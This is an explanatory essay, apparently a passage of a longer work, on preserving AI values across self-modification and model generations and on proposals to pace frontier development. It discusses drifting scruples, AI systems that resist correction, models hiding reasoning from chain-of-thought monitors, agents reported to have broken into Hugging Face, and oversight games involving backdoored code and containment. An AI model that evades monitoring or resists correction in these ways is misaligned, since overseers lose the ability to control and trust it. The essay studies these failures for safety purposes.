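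The final routine may be good, but the argument for the rule works only if whatever made the first version acceptable still holds after every change, and only exact properties are sure to last. If every routine returns the same position as the one before it for every name, the last returns the same positions as the first, even if the first version could not understand the last. Rough agreement can weaken with each change. If each version's account of its successor is right in 98 percent of situations, and the mistakes are independent, then after 35 changes all the accounts are right together in only about half of situations.

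In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) uses the term "compositional drift" for updates that each look reasonable where they are made but together produce behavior that nobody authorized.

### A scruple cut to 95 percent

Drift can also weaken the standard by which a system judges further changes. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million for every pill he takes, and that each pill makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might decide that five pills are safe, take them, and give the money to charity. But after five pills he has only 95 percent of his original pacifism, and he is comfortable with going a little lower. If he keeps reasoning this way after each pill, he eventually becomes a murderer.

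*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI that could make decisions faster if it spent less time checking whether they might hurt people. The AI is confident that a successor with 95 percent of its reluctance to hurt people would still never hurt anyone, so it makes the cut. The successor sets its own limit at 95 percent of what it has left. After t cuts, the remaining reluctance is

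Xₜ = 0.95ᵗ × X₀.

Two cuts leave 90.25 percent, which is already less than the first agent would have accepted. Fourteen leave about 49 percent.

The first agent may be right about how its immediate successor will treat people, but it is wrong about how that successor will change itself. A gate that examined only outward behavior would therefore miss the problem, while one that also required the agent to predict its successor's next changes might catch it. That prediction is hard because the agent must work out how a weaker scruple would affect the judgment of a mind smarter than its own. The effect may also appear ten changes later, so a ban on weakening the same scruple twice in a row would not prevent it.

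Such a shift can stay hidden for a long time. In another of the post's examples, an AI gradually comes to value people because they are the most intelligent species on Earth. It behaves exactly as before until more intelligent aliens invade, and then it sides with them.

An agent that foresaw the whole series of changes could refuse the first one. Alexander finds this too strict, since a Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism might act almost exactly like the original. He suggests a limit at 95 percent. To enforce it, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill. This arrangement is useful because the 95-percent Gandhi would prefer a limit at 90.

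### Guarding values without freezing them

One reader of the 2018 post objected that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so designers need not solve the problem for it. The post's author agreed that an AI would want to avoid drift, but not that it would be able to. An AI of roughly human intelligence, or somewhat above it, could sincerely want to keep a value and still wrongly judge a small adjustment to be safe. Everitt and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because the agent it shows to be harmless foresees what each change will do.

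Another reader questioned whether an agent should prevent all drift. Someone who discovers that two of their values conflict may have good reason to change one, and the original then looks like a mistake. A gate that preserved every value exactly would also block this kind of correction.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* proposes protecting an agent's capacity to be corrected. It calls an agent teachable if, after any sequence of permitted self-modifications, people can still give it new information, constraints or goals that change its decisions. An agent can lose this capacity the way the AI above loses its scruple, if each edit gives human corrections a little less weight.

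A tester could give each version the same set of corrections and measure how much its behavior changes in new situations. The tester should compare each result with the original version's, since a 5 percent drop in that change from one version to the next might look like noise. But the test shows only that people can change the agent's values, and they could change them for the worse.

### Comparing, budgeting and keeping old judges

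*SAHOO* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's overall drift by measuring each version against the first one, so that fluctuations between neighboring versions cannot hide a long-term trend. In the example of the weakened scruple, a limit of 5 percent measured this way would allow the first cut and stop the second.

However, the first version of a system can measure how far a later version has drifted without understanding the changes. The original name-searching program could count how often the final routine returns a different position from its own, but it could not determine whether the differences matter or what the routine would do with a new name. The more a system learns, the more of its drift consists of changes that the first version could not have evaluated.

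A total budget for change does not require the first version to judge anything. Gandhi's fence is a budget of five pills. A designer could instead allow endless changes that shrink quickly enough to keep their total within the budget. If the first change weakens a scruple by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent of what remains, the next by 1.25 percent and so on, the scruple never falls below 90 percent of its original strength. But later versions can then hardly change at all, even to repair a mistake.

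Choosing what to measure is also hard. Tallam points out that people can easily read an agent's written description of itself, find it harder to tell how its memories will affect its decisions, and can learn little from its weights. A budget that counted only the readable parts could remain almost unused while the agent changed a great deal.

Tallam showed this in a small experiment with an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original description of itself emphasized careful reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that favored quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. Another model scored how strongly the agent showed the new style on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after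 the restoration. The memories therefore preserved about two-thirds of the shift, even though the description was the same as at the start. Five tasks are too few for the exact fraction to mean much.

Anyone who wants to use an old version as a judge should therefore keep an unchanging copy of all of it, including its memories. The copy would not drift along with later versions, so the original Gandhi would reject the sixth pill however many later Gandhis approved of it. But the copy would also need someone to explain ideas it never learned, most obviously the version it is judging.

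In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* (2013), readers discussed a similar arrangement, in which the first and seventh stages of a person's changing values would argue with each other. One commenter was unsure whether even a text channel limited to if-then statements would prevent brainwashing, and also wondered how many people who were racist at the first stage would let the seventh convince them that racism is wrong. An old judge can thus be too easy or too hard to persuade. The safest questions to give it are ones it can answer for itself, such as whether the newest routine ever carries out a command on the original forbidden list.

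### A limit on everything the agent could become

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* is about whether an agent that redesigns how it learns can still learn from a finite amount of data. The paper, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, proposes limiting the range of things the agent could turn into.

An agent might fit a curve to some points and make the curve more flexible whenever this improves the fit. Each increase looks like progress, but a curve that could have passed through any points gives no reason to trust its prediction about the next one.

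The paper measures flexibility by VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. For a family of yes-or-no rules, this is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a capacity of 1. A single number can get either answer, depending on the threshold, but given two numbers, no threshold gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger. If the rules depend on whether a polynomial of degree d is positive, the capacity is d + 1, so it grows each time the agent raises the degree.

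Now let G contain every rule in every family that the agent's way of choosing changes could lead it to adopt. The main theorem is that

G is learnable ⇔ VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

Learnable here means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, wherever the examples come from. If G has finite capacity, with enough examples the measured error of every rule in G is close to its true error, including whichever rule the agent ends up with. If the capacity is infinite, for any number of examples there is a set of that size that G could fit whatever the answers were, so no fixed number is always enough.

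The limit must apply to G as a whole, because a limit on each version can fail to limit the chain, as the 95 percent rule did. Suppose each version of an agent can express exactly one rule. Every version then has a capacity of 0, but if the agent can change from any rule to any other, the capacity of G may be infinite.

The paper turns the theorem into a gate with two parts:

- **Validation:** on separate test data, the candidate's error must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to be wrong, and τ is the smallest real gain that the designer will accept.
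- **Capacity:** the candidate must belong to a family chosen before anyone looked at the test data, with a capacity no greater than K(m), a limit that depends on the number of training examples, m.

If ε is 1 percentage point and τ is 2, the measured error has to fall by 4 points. Each of the two measurements may be wrong by 1 point, so the true error falls by at least 2. Therefore, if the true error starts at 30 percent and the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

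These guarantees require data from a source that does not change, but a system that becomes more capable tends to reach new situations. They also require the gate to stay intact. An agent may benefit from loosening its own capacity limit, and the paper does not resolve how to protect a gate that the agent can edit. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn, because large neural networks often learn well without such guarantees.

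Bounded capacity has little to do with comprehensibility. A family containing one enormous neural network with fixed weights has a capacity of 0, though nobody may understand it. A list of exceptions that can grow forever is easy to read, but its capacity is unlimited. The gate would also let an agent weaken a scruple if this reduced its errors on the test data and kept its capacity within the limit. Still, like the gate, the comprehension rule needs to limit each step and also set a limit in advance on everything the chain can reach.

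### Goals that repair themselves

All these remedies try to restrict what changes can do. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, would add a mechanism that pulls a system back towards its goals. His *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) uses a mathematical result about contraction mappings, which bring points closer together. If every self-modification shrinks the distance between a system's actual goals and its intended ones, the system keeps approaching them however many changes it makes.

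*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) relaxes this condition. It lets a change push the system away from its goals if repair between changes brings it back far enough. For example, the system might store its commitment to honesty together with memories of how lying has harmed it. If something deleted the commitment, repair rules would rebuild it from the memories. The gate would compare the likely disruption from the next change with the system's capacity for repair, and might postpone the change while the system recovered.

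The central argument holds up in a simple model. Suppose that before each new 5 percent cut, the AI from the earlier example recovers half of the reluctance it has lost. If the shortfall just after a cut is g percentage points, then after the next cut it is

100 − 0.95 × (100 − g/2) = 5 + 0.475g.

The shortfall levels off at about 9.5 points, so the AI keeps at least 90 percent of its original reluctance after any number of cuts. Without repair, fourteen cuts removed more than half of it.

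This result depends on the repair process always keeping the original 100 percent as its target. If a successor adopts its weakened scruple as the new target, the scruple can start weakening again. A change in the system's concepts creates a similar risk. Goertzel would require a map from the old structure to the new one for each such change, so that the repair rules can reattach the goal in the right place. Whoever makes that map needs to understand both structures. As of July 2026, Goertzel had developed the mathematics but had not yet run the planned experiments.

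Self-repair can also preserve bad values. A reader of Goertzel's post pointed out that the distance measure detects departures from the current goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified revision. A system with a deeply rooted bad value might therefore treat people's corrections as damage and restore the value. Goertzel accepts that goals should change over time, but a gate that only weighs disruption against repair can't identify the good changes.

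### Why no fixed protocol may be enough

Kaarel, in *alignment is infinite*, argues that no method settled in advance can look after a mind that keeps getting smarter. The note belongs to the series *An Advent of Thought* (2025), in which Kaarel typically puts at least 85 percent confidence in each claim while worrying about being wrong about all of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is an endless variety of new ways of thinking that a mind might want to adopt.
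2. To handle one of them well, the mind usually has to think about that one in particular.
3. It can rarely do this far ahead of time. A way of thinking that is clear enough to study is often already in use or close to it, and understanding it often requires trying it out.
4. So a mind that keeps improving will keep meeting problems that its earlier plans did not cover.

Kaarel finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 picking out the internet as something to prepare for, or anyone understanding the axiomatic method in mathematics before people had developed it. Some important facts about that method became known only two thousand years later, with Gödel.

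Kaarel thinks a single fixed method for doing all this new thinking is about as likely as a fixed protocol for doing mathematics. Mathematicians have general tools but keep having to invent more, and a method for choosing methods would have the same problem.

The argument allows that a particular step may be a finite problem. Kaarel thinks making a system somewhat smarter than present-day humanity is one, since humanity next year will be such a system. A mind might even reach a point where it could reasonably expect things to go well for a long time, but it could not get there by following a textbook written at the start.

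Most of Kaarel's argument is compatible with the comprehension rule. Under the rule, each version examines the proposed change using everything it understands at the time, which is close to Kaarel's advice to be extremely careful when becoming smarter. The argument does count against permanently fixing one definition of understanding, such as 17 correct predictions out of 20.

The third step counts against the strictest form of the rule, which requires a system to understand a change before it takes effect. Kaarel allows that a mind might first try a new way of thinking in a laboratory setting, and a system could do this with an isolated copy. That would work for a new search routine but less well for something like language, because a mind without language could watch a copy that had learned to speak, but only the copy would understand what it was saying.

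But if each version may redefine understanding, the gate's standard can gradually weaken, just as the scruple did. Suppose each version thinks it harmless to require one fewer correct prediction than the last. After fourteen changes, a gate that first required 17 correct predictions out of 20 would require only 3. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* lists as an open question how safety requirements persist when systems based on language models revise and reuse their methods of improvement over long sequences of updates.

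A designer could let the system tighten its standard freely but require outside approval before it loosens it. This works as long as people can tell which of two standards is stricter. Requiring 17 correct predictions is stricter than requiring 16, but a test designed for a new kind of concept may be neither stricter nor looser than the old test, because the old test did not apply to that concept.

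## AI generations that check the next generation

AI companies face the problem of approving a successor each time they replace a model. Their staff decide whether to train, use and release the next model, and they rely on the models they already have. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes one common method, in which developers reward a model in training for actions that fit a written specification or "constitution", usually as judged by an AI.

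It is not obvious what counts as the current version here. The company and its models together are a better candidate than the present model alone, which does not choose its successor. Together they propose, carry out, and accept or reject each change. But their understanding is scattered, and perhaps nobody can give even a rough account of the new model as a whole. One engineer may know what is in the training data and another how the training code works, while copies of the present model have read thousands of test transcripts.

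Q Home's chain at least required each model to work out how its successor's plans would affect what it values. None of the arrangements that AI companies use or are discussing requires the current model to understand its successor, and at most the current model has to recognize bad behavior.

### Many copies overseeing a slightly stronger model

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is a theoretical design for passing oversight from one generation to the next. Suppose the current model, A₀, can check one page of code for security holes.

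1. A person gives a hundred-page program to a group of copies of A₀. A hundred copies check one page each, others check how the pages work together, and the person combines their reports.
2. The company trains a new model, A₁, to check whole programs by itself. The group grades A₁'s work during training.
3. Copies of A₁ form the next group, which oversees the training of A₂.

The group is slower and more expensive than A₁, but it should be better at the task. In the same way, a panel of doctors who discuss a case for a week may do better than one slightly more skilled doctor with ten minutes.

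The group has to be at least as good at judging A₁'s work as A₁ is at doing it. It also has to be as well-behaved as its members, since harmless pieces of work can add up to something harmful. Finally, training has to give A₁ the same good qualities in situations that the group never graded.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that each step needs to preserve only the broad quality of corrigibility, not an exact set of values. A corrigible system helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted goal persists, but a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's. Even if it is partly wrong about those preferences, it can tell that the overseer would want the error to shrink. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine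 instead of on a balance beam.

Goertzel's self-repairing goals fail if a successor adopts a weakened moral constraint as its new target. A corrigible system's target is what its overseers want, so the target does not weaken along with the system. But this protection depends on why the system accepts correction. If it does so only because it believes it shares its overseer's long-term values, a small difference between those values could make the system and its overseer adversaries.

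Yudkowsky objected that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so the system would not treat it as a principle to look up and reinterpret. He granted that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned skill can, and that being corrigible does not protect against such failures.

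There is now some evidence that training passes on good behavior unevenly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

The main objection to iterated amplification is that the overseer may not know what the trained model knows. Training changes A₁'s weights in whatever way earns good grades, so A₁ may learn to recognize security holes by patterns that no copy of A₀ could put into words. The group can confirm a reported hole by breaking in, but if A₁ reports that the program is safe, the group cannot tell whether A₁ has detected a hole and not reported it. The stolen diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano co-wrote four years later, presents the same difficulty.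 Adding copies helps only if the group can find the missing knowledge by splitting the question into parts.

Even if the group grades A₁ correctly, no member has to understand A₁. Each copy follows its own page, much as the person who read the calculus box's code followed each instruction.

### Small biases that grow over generations

Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler studied what could go wrong when each AI shapes the training of the next. They tentatively consider changes to training data riskier than changes to training algorithms, because a model gets most of its behavior from its data. A new network design might make a model worse at some tasks, but it is unlikely to make the model more hostile.

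In one example, a model prepares data for its successor by removing texts it judges implausible. If it is slightly biased against a group of people, it will remove favorable texts about them too often, and the next model will be more biased. Suppose each generation removes 10 percent of the favorable texts and 5 percent of the unfavorable ones. If the two kinds were equally common at the start, only about 37 percent of the remaining texts would be favorable after ten generations, even if the filter's bias never grew.

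The meaning of a model's words can also drift. Pope and colleagues mention that training a model to solve math problems can make its answers more accurate but add mistakes to its written reasoning. An overseer who reads the reasoning would then learn less about how the model reached its answer.

They propose comparing each model with the one before it, without deciding in advance what to look for:

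1. Collect many conversations from both models.
2. Sort the conversations into clusters by topic, and have a model label each cluster.
3. Count how much of each cluster comes from the new model. If it produced 90 percent of a cluster labeled "positive statements about geese", training has probably made it fonder of geese.
4. Ask a model whether the differences match what the developers intended.

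Step 4 is close to the comprehension rule, because the present model could judge the differences and reject one that nobody can explain. But the step covers only behavior that appears in the sample. A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations would probably produce no cluster.

### How large a gap an overseer can handle

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues estimated how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They treat it as a game in which a stronger model tries to get away with something and a weaker one tries to stop it. They rate the players with Elo scores, as chess organizations do. The difference between two scores predicts how often the lower-rated player wins:

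chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With no gap, the chance is 50 percent. With a gap of 400 points, it is about 9 percent.

Each AI model has one score for general ability and separate scores for its skill at each role in each game. The researchers model skill at a game as flat while a player is too weak to play properly, then rising linearly with general ability, and leveling off once more ability no longer helps. A 400-point lead in general ability can therefore produce a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

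After testing this idea on a version of Nim, in which players take objects from piles, they applied it to four games that resemble oversight. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Defeat arguments for a false answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Expose secret enemies within a group | 13.5% |
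| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The rates for this method fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. The researchers also worked out how many steps give the best chance of success.

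A simplified version of their model shows why there is a best number of checks. Suppose an overseer has a built-in advantage worth 400 points, so it wins 91 percent of the time against an equally capable model. The company wants its final model to be 1,600 points above the first overseer, and every check along the way has to succeed.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
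|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 400 | 50% | 6% |
| 8 | 200 | 76% | 11% |
| 16 | 100 | 85% | 7% |
| 32 | 50 | 88% | 2% |

Smaller steps help at first because each check gets easier. Beyond about eight steps, the additional chances to fail outweigh that benefit. Without the built-in advantage, even the smallest step would have close to a 50% chance of success, and every additional step would make overall success less likely.

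This result is a warning for the comprehension rule, which also relies on small steps. The overseer in the example loses 9 percent of the time, however small the step. A long chain is safe only if the chance of failure at each step keeps shrinking, as Scrivens showed for gates in general.

The games are pessimistic in assuming that every new model is trying to beat its overseer. If most are not, a failed check usually does no harm. Developers can also repeat tests, isolate the new model and limit what it may do. But an overseer may win such a game without understanding how its opponent works.

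### The pace of the steps in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On November 5, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and roughly estimated that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

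People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

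Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish said publishing it could help other developers go faster. The benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

If a company's models improve twice as fast and it still replaces them every six months, each new model is twice as large an improvement over the last. To keep the improvements the same size, the company would have to replace its models every three months, which gives its overseers half as long to examine each one.

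Pachocki acknowledges that the people approving these steps understand little about the models. Researchers can study small mechanisms inside a network, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and the results get harder to interpret as the models improve. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will generalize to new situations. It is also becoming hard to judge how capable a model is, because it surpasses people in some ways and not in others.

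To monitor its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki therefore expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

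### Limits measured by perplexity

Pachocki proposed a way to measure the steps in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which appeared in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text that it was not trained on. A lower number means better predictions. For example:

If a model gives the next two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones.

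OpenAI reports a model's loss, which is the logarithm of the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. On the company's main test data, its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to 2.7 and 2.5 tokens. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens.

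Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

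Nobody may understand what a small change in perplexity will bring. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits, adjusted over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. They think perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds. For the first threshold, they say the safeguards should concern how well people can monitor the models.

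Altman and Brockman would limit AI because they think AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The comprehension rule doesn't prevent this, since a chain of models could satisfy it at every step and still end with a system that no person could follow. Altman and Brockman instead compare AI with people, and would raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

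### What perplexity leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published the same measurements for Anthropic's models. But he does not think loss alone is enough to set a limit, because it describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for tasks such as solving science problems and writing working code. This can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

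OpenAI's own models show how large the difference can be. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the figures that Kaplan compared, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

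Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. For instance, a company might omit from pretraining the kind of text regulators use to measure loss, then teach the missing skills later. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want.

Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including that written reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Companies also test on different data, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, and neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman suggest using it alone.

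Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. According to IT之家, Kaplan agrees that stronger models can do more reasoning that never appears in their chain of thought. But Kaplan thinks that if developers make the monitoring models stronger in proportion, the monitors can still detect particular kinds of misbehavior, such as escaping from an isolated environment or tampering with a test. This would keep the gap between overseer and overseen roughly constant, but the nested-oversight estimates suggest that a constant gap is not enough for a long chain of checks unless each one is very reliable.

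### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would limit both the size of each step and how soon the next one can follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

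As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous. The six waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

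Even a long wait would not stop development, because a company could keep building the next model with help from older ones. It would lose only the extra speed that the newest model provides, though that speed may be valuable if most of the current acceleration comes from AI, as METR estimates.

A wait could also change how much capability increases from one generation to the next. If every generation requires a 90-day wait, a company has a reason to train fewer generations with larger capability gaps between them, which makes each successor harder to oversee. If only a "much more capable" model triggers the wait, the company could instead train many models that each improve by just less than the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through a full wait.

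During the wait, the company's staff and its present models could study the new model. But the wait ends whether or not they have learned anything, unless an agency extends it. Amodei's outline addresses this separately by letting regulators block the training or use of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though it does not specify the thresholds.

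### Whether the proposals limit incomprehensibility

| Proposal | Speed | Capability | Incomprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits on perplexity | Only if developers reach a limit too early | Yes, mainly from pretraining | Through an undefined milestone |
| Limits on AI relative to people | Only if developers reach a limit too early | Yes | Through monitoring, at the first threshold |
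| Kaplan's combination | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing whether models can evade monitoring |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking models whose safety has not kept up | Only for blocked models | Yes | Only if "safety" includes understanding |

When these proposals address incomprehensibility, they mostly rely on monitoring, which is less demanding than understanding. A monitor may catch a model tampering with a test even if nobody expected it to try, just as a guard watching security cameras can notice a burglar without being able to predict how the next one will get in.

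A company could limit incomprehensible changes more directly by adapting the prediction gate for coding agents. The company's people and models would predict a new model's abilities and side effects before training it. If the results included too many surprises, the company would not let the new model work on its successor until they could explain those surprises. By this standard, developers would not be ready to train a model with a loss of 0.70, since Pachocki cannot say what new abilities to expect from it.
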